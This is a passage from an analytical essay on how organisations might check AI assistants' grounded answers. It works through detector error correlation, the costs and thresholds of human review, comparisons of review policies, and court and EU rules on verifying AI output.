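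Repair did even more harm to error-free answers. Software edited 83.5% of the flagged answers that people had marked as clean, and deletion removed about a quarter of those answers' text on average. If the same share applied to the organisation's 980 false alarms, software would edit about 820 sound answers a month to repair some of the 160 wrong ones. Deleting the tank size from the heater answer would do little harm, but deleting the 24-month warranty period would leave the employee without the main fact they needed.

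Xiong and colleagues had the model that wrote each answer revise it after RAGLens highlighted suspicious words. In a sample of 45 answers that people checked, the share with errors fell from 71% to 56%. More than half still had errors, so a person would also have to read the revised versions.

### Checks that fail together

Adding a second detector seems an obvious way to catch more errors. If two detectors each miss 20% of errors, independently of each other, both will miss 20% × 20%, or 4%. The organisation would then have only eight undetected errors among its 200, provided that somebody correctly dealt with everything either detector flagged. More generally, if each detector misses a share *m* of errors and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then

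P(both miss) = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

With a correlation of zero, this gives the 4%. If the detectors always miss the same errors, the correlation is one and the second detector catches no additional errors, so 40 remain.

Language models' errors are strongly correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two detectors' misses were equally correlated, both would miss about 26 of the organisation's 200 errors, rather than the eight expected if their misses were independent.

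Buying the second detector from another company may not help much. The errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open-weight one was only 0.07. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time on these pairs, and a vote that included them was slightly less accurate than a vote among the three leading models.

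Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a task closer to checking a grounded answer. Nine models from seven families decided whether one text supported another, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth is roughly

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *ρ* is now the average correlation between the judges' errors. On one set of 1,000 items this was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Even when they were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

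Some of those shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed. But differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. Tamber and colleagues' results also suggest that adding judges has limited value. On FaithBench, combining several models did no better than using o3-mini alone.

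These experiments compare one judge with another, but the organisation needs to know how often a checker misses the assistant's mistakes. There is some reason to expect the two to make the same mistakes. Kohli cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which, on some tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Xiong and colleagues note that language models used as judges struggle with errors made by the same model. If the assistant wrote that customers must register because most manufacturers require it, a checker with similar training may misread the terms in the same way. But the checker has an easier task, because it only has to compare one claim with the text, not write an answer. These results don't show how far that offsets the effect of similar training.

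People and detectors may also find the same errors difficult. A second check would then be less useful, but reviewing only the flagged answers would miss fewer errors. Suppose reviewers still catch 70% of errors overall, but 75% of the 160 that the detector flags and half of the 40 that it misses. Reviewing only the flagged answers would then leave 80 errors, compared with 88 if reviewers caught 70% of both groups, because they would have missed more of the other 40 anyway.

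A checker that relies on the same documents as the writer will miss every error that those documents support, however different the two models are. Yu and colleagues list this among RT4CHART's limitations. Suppose 90 of the organisation's 200 errors came from outdated documents. The detector would flag 80% of the other 110, or 88, and miss all 90. If people then caught 70% of the flagged errors, about 138 of the 200 would remain, compared with 88 if the detector had flagged 80% of all 200.

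A reviewer who opens the 2023 guide to check the promise of free collection will find it there too. To catch the error, the reviewer or the software would need a source the assistant didn't use, such as the current price list or a register of withdrawn documents.

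## Which answers should a person check, and how thoroughly?

Checking each answer against the current price list as well as the cited guide takes longer, and most answers turn out to be right anyway. Whether the extra time is well spent depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how likely the check is to catch the error, and how much harm the error would do.

### When a check pays for itself

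Let *p* be the share of answers that are materially wrong, *c* the catch rate of a check, and *k* its cost per answer. Let *L* be the loss avoided by catching an error before anyone acts on it, minus the cost of correcting it. Checking one answer then saves *p* × *c* × *L* on average, so a check pays for itself when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*, which is the same as *L* > *k* / (*p* × *c*).

Suppose a quick check costs $20 and catches 70% of errors. At the organisation's error rate of 2%, the check saves money only if an error would cost more than $20 / (0.02 × 0.7), or about $1,430.

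A thorough check costs $120 and catches 95% of errors. It costs $100 more than the quick check and raises the catch rate by 25 percentage points, so it is worth choosing over the quick check only if an error would cost more than 100 / (0.02 × 0.25), or $20,000. If the only alternative were no check at all, the threshold would be about $6,320. The table shows the average cost per answer, including the check and the errors that remain.

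| Loss from one error | No check | Quick check | Thorough check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $20 | $26 | $121 |
| $5,000 | $100 | $50 | $125 |
| $10,000 | $200 | $80 | $130 |
| $50,000 | $1,000 | $320 | $170 |

As the system improves, fewer answers are worth checking. If the error rate fell to 0.2%, the quick check would be worthwhile only when an error would cost more than about $14,290, or more than $20,000 if reviewers caught just half of these rarer errors.

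Reviewers also question answers that are correct. If they did so for 4% of correct answers, and each false alarm wasted $50 of somebody's time, the cost of the quick check would rise to about $22 and the original threshold to about $1,570.

The result also depends on whose losses we include in *L*. If the heater company's assistant wrongly tells an employee that customers must register, the company may reject a valid claim. The customer then pays for a repair, and the company saves money. A company that counted only its own losses would have no reason to check that sentence.

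Penalties can give people a reason to check. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers check AI-written briefs because courts have made the consequences of not checking worse than the effort of checking. Many lawyers still don't check, as the court cases in Charlotin's database show. Penalties also give lawyers more reason to look for invented cases than for misread rulings, because misreadings are harder to prove.

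### How long a careful check takes

The $20 and $120 are invented, but the HalluHard test gives some idea of how long real checking takes. Fan and colleagues tested their judge against labels from two postgraduate students, who took around 10 hours to check more than 120 claims in ten answers. The 10 hours is "for both annotators", which could mean ten hours each or ten hours between them. Each student therefore spent between 30 minutes and an hour per answer, or roughly 2.5 to 5 minutes per claim. They had to understand the academic papers before they could judge whether the papers supported the claims.

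At that pace, checking the five claims in the heater answer would take 12.5 to 25 minutes. If a support employee costs the company $48 an hour, the check would cost $10 to $20, so $20 is a realistic price for fully checking a short answer. For a lawyer who costs $120 an hour, $20 would pay for ten minutes, enough to check two to four claims. Fully checking a 12-claim answer would cost $60 to $120.

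Checking all 50,000 claims in the organisation's monthly answers would take 2,100 to 4,200 hours, or the full working time of 13 to 26 people. Warranty terms are easier to read than academic papers, so the checking might take less time than this.

Even at this pace, the students agreed on whether the reference was right for only 93.5% of claims, and on whether the source supported the claim for only 92.5%. When two students disagreed about support, one of them must have been wrong, so on average each student misjudged at least 3.75% of the claims. If such disagreements were spread evenly, two reviewers would differ on at least one claim in about a third of five-claim answers. This suggests that a 95% catch rate is an ambitious target, even for a reviewer who spends an hour on each answer. We can't calculate the students' actual catch rate from these figures, because their mistakes could be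 false alarms as well as missed errors.

Reviewers can save time by checking only the claims that matter most. Whether the company repairs the failed heater depends on the length of the warranty and the registration rule, not on the size of the tank. Suppose $5 of the $20 check is spent on the most important claims and catches 35% of material errors, while the other $15 catches another 35%. The $5 pays for itself if an error would cost more than about $710, and the $15 only if it would cost more than about $2,140. If the cost of an error is between those figures, it makes sense to check only the most important claims.

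### Four review policies compared

Suppose 9,000 of the organisation's monthly answers concern routine matters, where an error costs $300, and the other 1,000 concern high-stakes matters, where an error costs $10,000. If both groups have an error rate of 2%, the routine answers contain 180 errors and the high-stakes answers contain 20. The organisation could have people check everything, only the high-stakes answers, only the answers that a detector flags, or a random 5%. The table uses the $20 check for every option and the detector from the previous section's example, which catches 80% of errors and has a 10% false-alarm rate. It leaves out the detector's small running cost.

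| Policy | Answers checked | Cost of checking | Errors found | Errors left | Loss from errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | $0 | 0 | 200 | $254,000 | $254,000 |
| Check everything | 10,000 | $200,000 | 140 | 60 | $76,200 | $276,200 |
| Check high-stakes answers | 1,000 | $20,000 | 14 | 186 | $114,000 | $134,000 |
| Check flagged answers | 1,140 | $22,800 | 112 | 88 | $111,760 | $134,560 |
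| Audit a random 5% | 500 | $10,000 | 7 | 193 | $245,110 | $255,110 |
| Check high-stakes and flagged answers | 2,026 | $40,520 | 115 | 85 | $83,760 | $124,280 |

Checking every answer finds the most errors, but it costs more than checking none. An error costs $1,270 on average, and the quick check saves money only if that average is above $1,430.

Checking the flagged answers finds eight times as many errors as checking the high-stakes ones, but the total cost is almost the same because most of those errors cost little. A manager who compared the two policies by the number of errors found would greatly overestimate the financial difference between them.

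The cheapest policy in the table combines the two, and the cost rule explains why. A flagged answer has a 14% chance of being wrong instead of 2%, so checking it saves money if an error would cost more than about $200. Errors in routine answers cost more than that, so people should check the routine answers that are flagged. An answer without a flag has only a 0.45% chance of being wrong, so an error would have to cost more than about $6,330 to justify a check. Errors in high-stakes answers do cost more than that, so people should check those answers whether or not the detector flags them.

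Checking answers according to their stakes works only if somebody can tell in advance which ones are high-stakes. If the organisation misclassified 200 of the 1,000 high-stakes answers as routine and checked only the other 800, it would save $4,000 on checking but lose another $28,000 to errors. Software can sort questions by topic, but the employee who asked is often a better judge of what depends on the answer.

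The comparison also depends on what causes the errors. The detector misses errors that come from outdated documents, so its flags would be less useful to a company with many old files.

### What an audit is for

A 5% audit covers 500 answers, which contain about ten material errors. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors find seven of them, leaving 193 of the month's 200 in place. Removing those seven errors saves less than the audit costs.

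The sample check is valuable because it provides the error rate and catch rate that the cost rule needs, and the organisation has no other reliable way to find them. Finding seven errors in 500 answers gives an observed error rate of 1.4%. Reviewers catch only 70% of errors, so the true rate is 1.4% divided by 0.7, or 2%. A manager who skipped the division would underestimate the number of errors by 60 a month.

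One month's audit gives only a rough estimate. With seven errors found, the true error rate could plausibly be from 0.8% to 4.1%, even if the organisation knows its catch rate exactly. A year of similar results, with 84 errors found in 6,000 answers, would narrow the range to about 1.6% to 2.5%.

The organisation can estimate the catch rate by having two people check the same answers separately. Suppose each finds seven errors, and five of them are the same. The second reviewer has found five of the first reviewer's seven, which suggests a catch rate of about 71% and a total of 7 × 7 / 5, or about ten errors. The method overestimates the catch rate if both reviewers miss the same difficult errors. It also needs several months of audits, because with counts this small, one more or one fewer shared error would change the result considerably.

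An audit can also pay for itself by finding a cause that many errors share. If one of the seven errors led the company to remove an old guide that was causing 40 errors a month, at $1,270 each, the company would save about $50,800 a month, five times the cost of the audit.

### What courts and legislators require

Lawyers can't decide what to check by cost alone. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had filed citations invented by a chatbot. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the court applied an existing procedural rule and its inherent powers, and the lawyers were at fault for failing to verify the citations.

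In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the English High Court ruled that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check its accuracy against authoritative sources before using it to advise clients or argue in court. The court made no exception for minor points, and the duty also covers lawyers who rely on a colleague's AI research, just as it covers those who rely on a trainee's work.

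Their list of authoritative sources includes the databases of reputable legal publishers. Some of those publishers also sell AI assistants that write answers from the same databases, and Magesh and colleagues found that these answers can be wrong. The safe reading is that a lawyer has to open the case itself, because a second assistant's answer would also need checking.

One passage in the case shows why reading the source matters. A barrister had written that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to provide interim accommodation while it reviews a homelessness decision, but the section uses the word "may". The section is real, so checking that it exists would not have revealed the mistake.

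The High Court can respond to false material with public criticism, costs orders, referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings or referral to the police. It warned that public criticism alone will rarely be enough. Contempt requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or didn't honestly believe it was true, so carelessness is not sufficient. The court also expects managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures to make sure lawyers comply.

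Opponents can expose errors too. The New Zealand Law Society's *Case Law AI* describes a solicitor whose application cited authorities that turned out to be fictitious. When the other side's solicitors asked for copies, the solicitor didn't reply, and filed a new application asking the court to disregard the first. The court ordered the solicitor's firm to pay wasted costs.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) is closer to the cost rule. It advises lawyers to match how much they check to the tool and the task, and allows less checking where earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, objects that lawyers seldom have such a basis. A tool that summarises short documents well may do badly at drafting arguments from long ones, and nobody publishes comparable error rates for each legal task.

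New York's state courts adopted a policy in March 2026 that permits AI in filings and offers a model rule that judges may adopt. Under that rule, anyone who files a document must carefully review the AI-assisted parts and independently ensure that they contain no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. A signature certifies that the review took place. People who represent themselves have the same duty, although they are the least able to carry it out. Williams explains that the court system considers general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal research and writing by its own judges and staff.

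In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to the trade body Leaseurope.

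The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national enforcement arrangements. It also relaxes a duty that covers far more organisations. Companies that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

Most grounded assistants will probably fall outside Article 14. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that a system designed to help a judge research or apply the law is high-risk. That category doesn't cover a tool that only lawyers use. An assistant that answers warranty questions is even less likely to count as high-risk, so the heater company will have to decide for itself how much to check.

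### Does checking use up the time saved?

If people must check everything an assistant writes, it may save them no time. Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer in Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that as AI saves lawyers more time, their need to verify its output will grow to match, so the net value is often negligible. He reasons that AI models cannot tell whether a statement is true, that nobody can see how they produced it, and that lawyers must stand by the accuracy of everything they produce.

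Yuvaraj describes the paradox as a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). It would hold when checking an answer takes at least as much time as the AI saved in producing it. Suppose a 12-claim research answer takes 15 minutes to produce with AI, and 30 minutes to an hour to check at the pace of the HalluHard students. If a lawyer would need four hours to write it without AI, using AI still saves about three hours. If the lawyer would need only 45 minutes, using AI saves no time at the faster checking pace and adds half an hour at the slower one.

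The paradox holds for some tasks, but there's no general reason for checking time to grow to match the time saved. Checking time depends mostly on how many claims there are and how hard the sources are to read. A faster model that wrote the same 12 claims would not add to it, but one that wrote longer answers would. GPT-5.2 wrote longer answers when more reasoning led it to cite more references.

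Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), an article on a Canadian legal website, replies that lawyers have always verified junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports. This is partly right, because a lawyer who finds a case by hand also has to read it, so only the additional checking counts against AI. But a reader pointed out in a comment that AI creates a new kind of work, because proving that a case doesn't exist can take a long time. That problem is smaller with grounded systems, where checkers spend most of their time reading real documents.

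Slaw criticises Yuvaraj for having no time-and-motion data on how long lawyers spend checking AI answers, but provides no timings either. Williams cites a 2026 survey in which 83% of in-house legal leaders couldn't measure whether their AI spending was working.

How thoroughly to check an answer also depends on the stakes. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes verification as a light burden for low-stakes tasks and a heavy one for core legal work. Under the cost rule, answers whose errors would have the least serious consequences need no check at all, which preserves the full time saving. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* says AI may change other businesses more than law because their mistakes have less serious consequences.

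According to LLRX, Yuvaraj also concludes that automated checks don't reduce the work of verification, since they may have the same flaws. That seems too strong. In the comparison of policies above, checking only the flagged answers cut the reading by almost 90% and left 28 more errors than checking everything. That trade may be unacceptable for a court filing, but it is acceptable for many office tasks.

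Williams lists what a lawyer can do when checking AI output takes a lot of time: decline the task, do it without AI, use AI only for the parts that are easy to verify, check everything anyway, or check part of it and accept the remaining risk. Using AI only for the easily verified parts is often the most attractive choice. For example, an assistant can save time by finding candidate cases, which the lawyer then reads instead of relying on its summaries.

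### When review gives false assurance

A review requirement can also make an organisation feel safer than it is. Williams argues that courts and law firms rely on procedure because they lack evidence about how often the tools fail. They write policies, run training courses and require sign-offs, all of which are easy to document, and this creates an "illusion of diligence". In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing hallucinations and had to attend training on AI tools.

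The case shows that a policy can fail, but not how often, because the filings that a policy kept free of errors go unreported. In the experiments, physicians and radiologists caught errors at low rates, which is better evidence that review often achieves less than people assume.

False assurance does the most harm when it changes what people use the system for. Suppose a company lets its assistant answer questions where an error costs $10,000 only because a person reviews each answer. The assistant answers 1,000 of these questions a month and gets 20 wrong. Managers believe the reviewers catch 95% of errors, so they expect one to get through, at a cost of $10,000. If the reviewers catch 30%, as the physicians did, 14 will get through and cost $140,000. Reviewing the answers is still better than not reviewing them, but the company was wrong to allow the questions based on a catch rate that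 nobody had measured.

Many companies track the share of AI drafts that reviewers accept without changes, but Williams notes that a high share could mean either a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. An audit by a second person can show which is true.

Williams is more pessimistic about omissions. He argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work, because nothing in an answer shows what is missing, so reviewing the output can't be enough "even in principle". That is true of a reviewer who has only the answer. But an experienced employee may know which exclusions to expect, and the physicians who checked AI drafts did no worse on omissions than on other errors. A list of points that every warranty answer must cover would help less experienced reviewers notice omissions too.

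### Comparing AI with the work it replaces

An error rate of 2% is easier to accept if employees working without AI get 3% of answers wrong. Slaw accuses Yuvaraj of assuming that people are more accurate than machines, and describes lawyers who read summaries instead of full judgments and copy old arguments without rereading the cases they cite. The reader who commented on the article said they had never seen this in more than 30 years of practice, and argued that traditional research at least leads lawyers to real cases. Both accounts are based on personal experience, and neither gives a measured error rate for legal work done without AI.

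Studies from other professions can't fill the gap. Williams describes a lawyer at a legal aid organisation who wanted to know how AI compared with existing services and had to rely on studies from medicine. The right comparison also depends on the user. Low-income Americans receive too little help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems, so many of them wouldn't get a lawyer's answer if they didn't use AI. They are also the least able to tell when the AI is wrong.

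Counting errors would still not be enough to compare the assistant with employees who answer from memory. Those employees make many different mistakes, which colleagues may correct, while an assistant with an outdated guide gives every employee the same wrong answer.

The number of errors employees would make without the assistant matters for deciding whether to use it, but not for deciding whether to check its answers. If employees alone would make 300 material errors a month and the assistant makes 200, the company is better off with the assistant even if nobody checks its answers. But a $20 check that catches 70% of the assistant's errors pays for itself when an error would cost more than $1,430, however many errors employees would make alone.

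The same rule applies to the employees' own answers. At an error rate of 3%, checking them would pay for itself above about $950, a lower threshold than for the assistant. If the company reviews every AI answer about expensive repairs but none of its employees' answers, it is spending its reviewers' time on the more accurate group.
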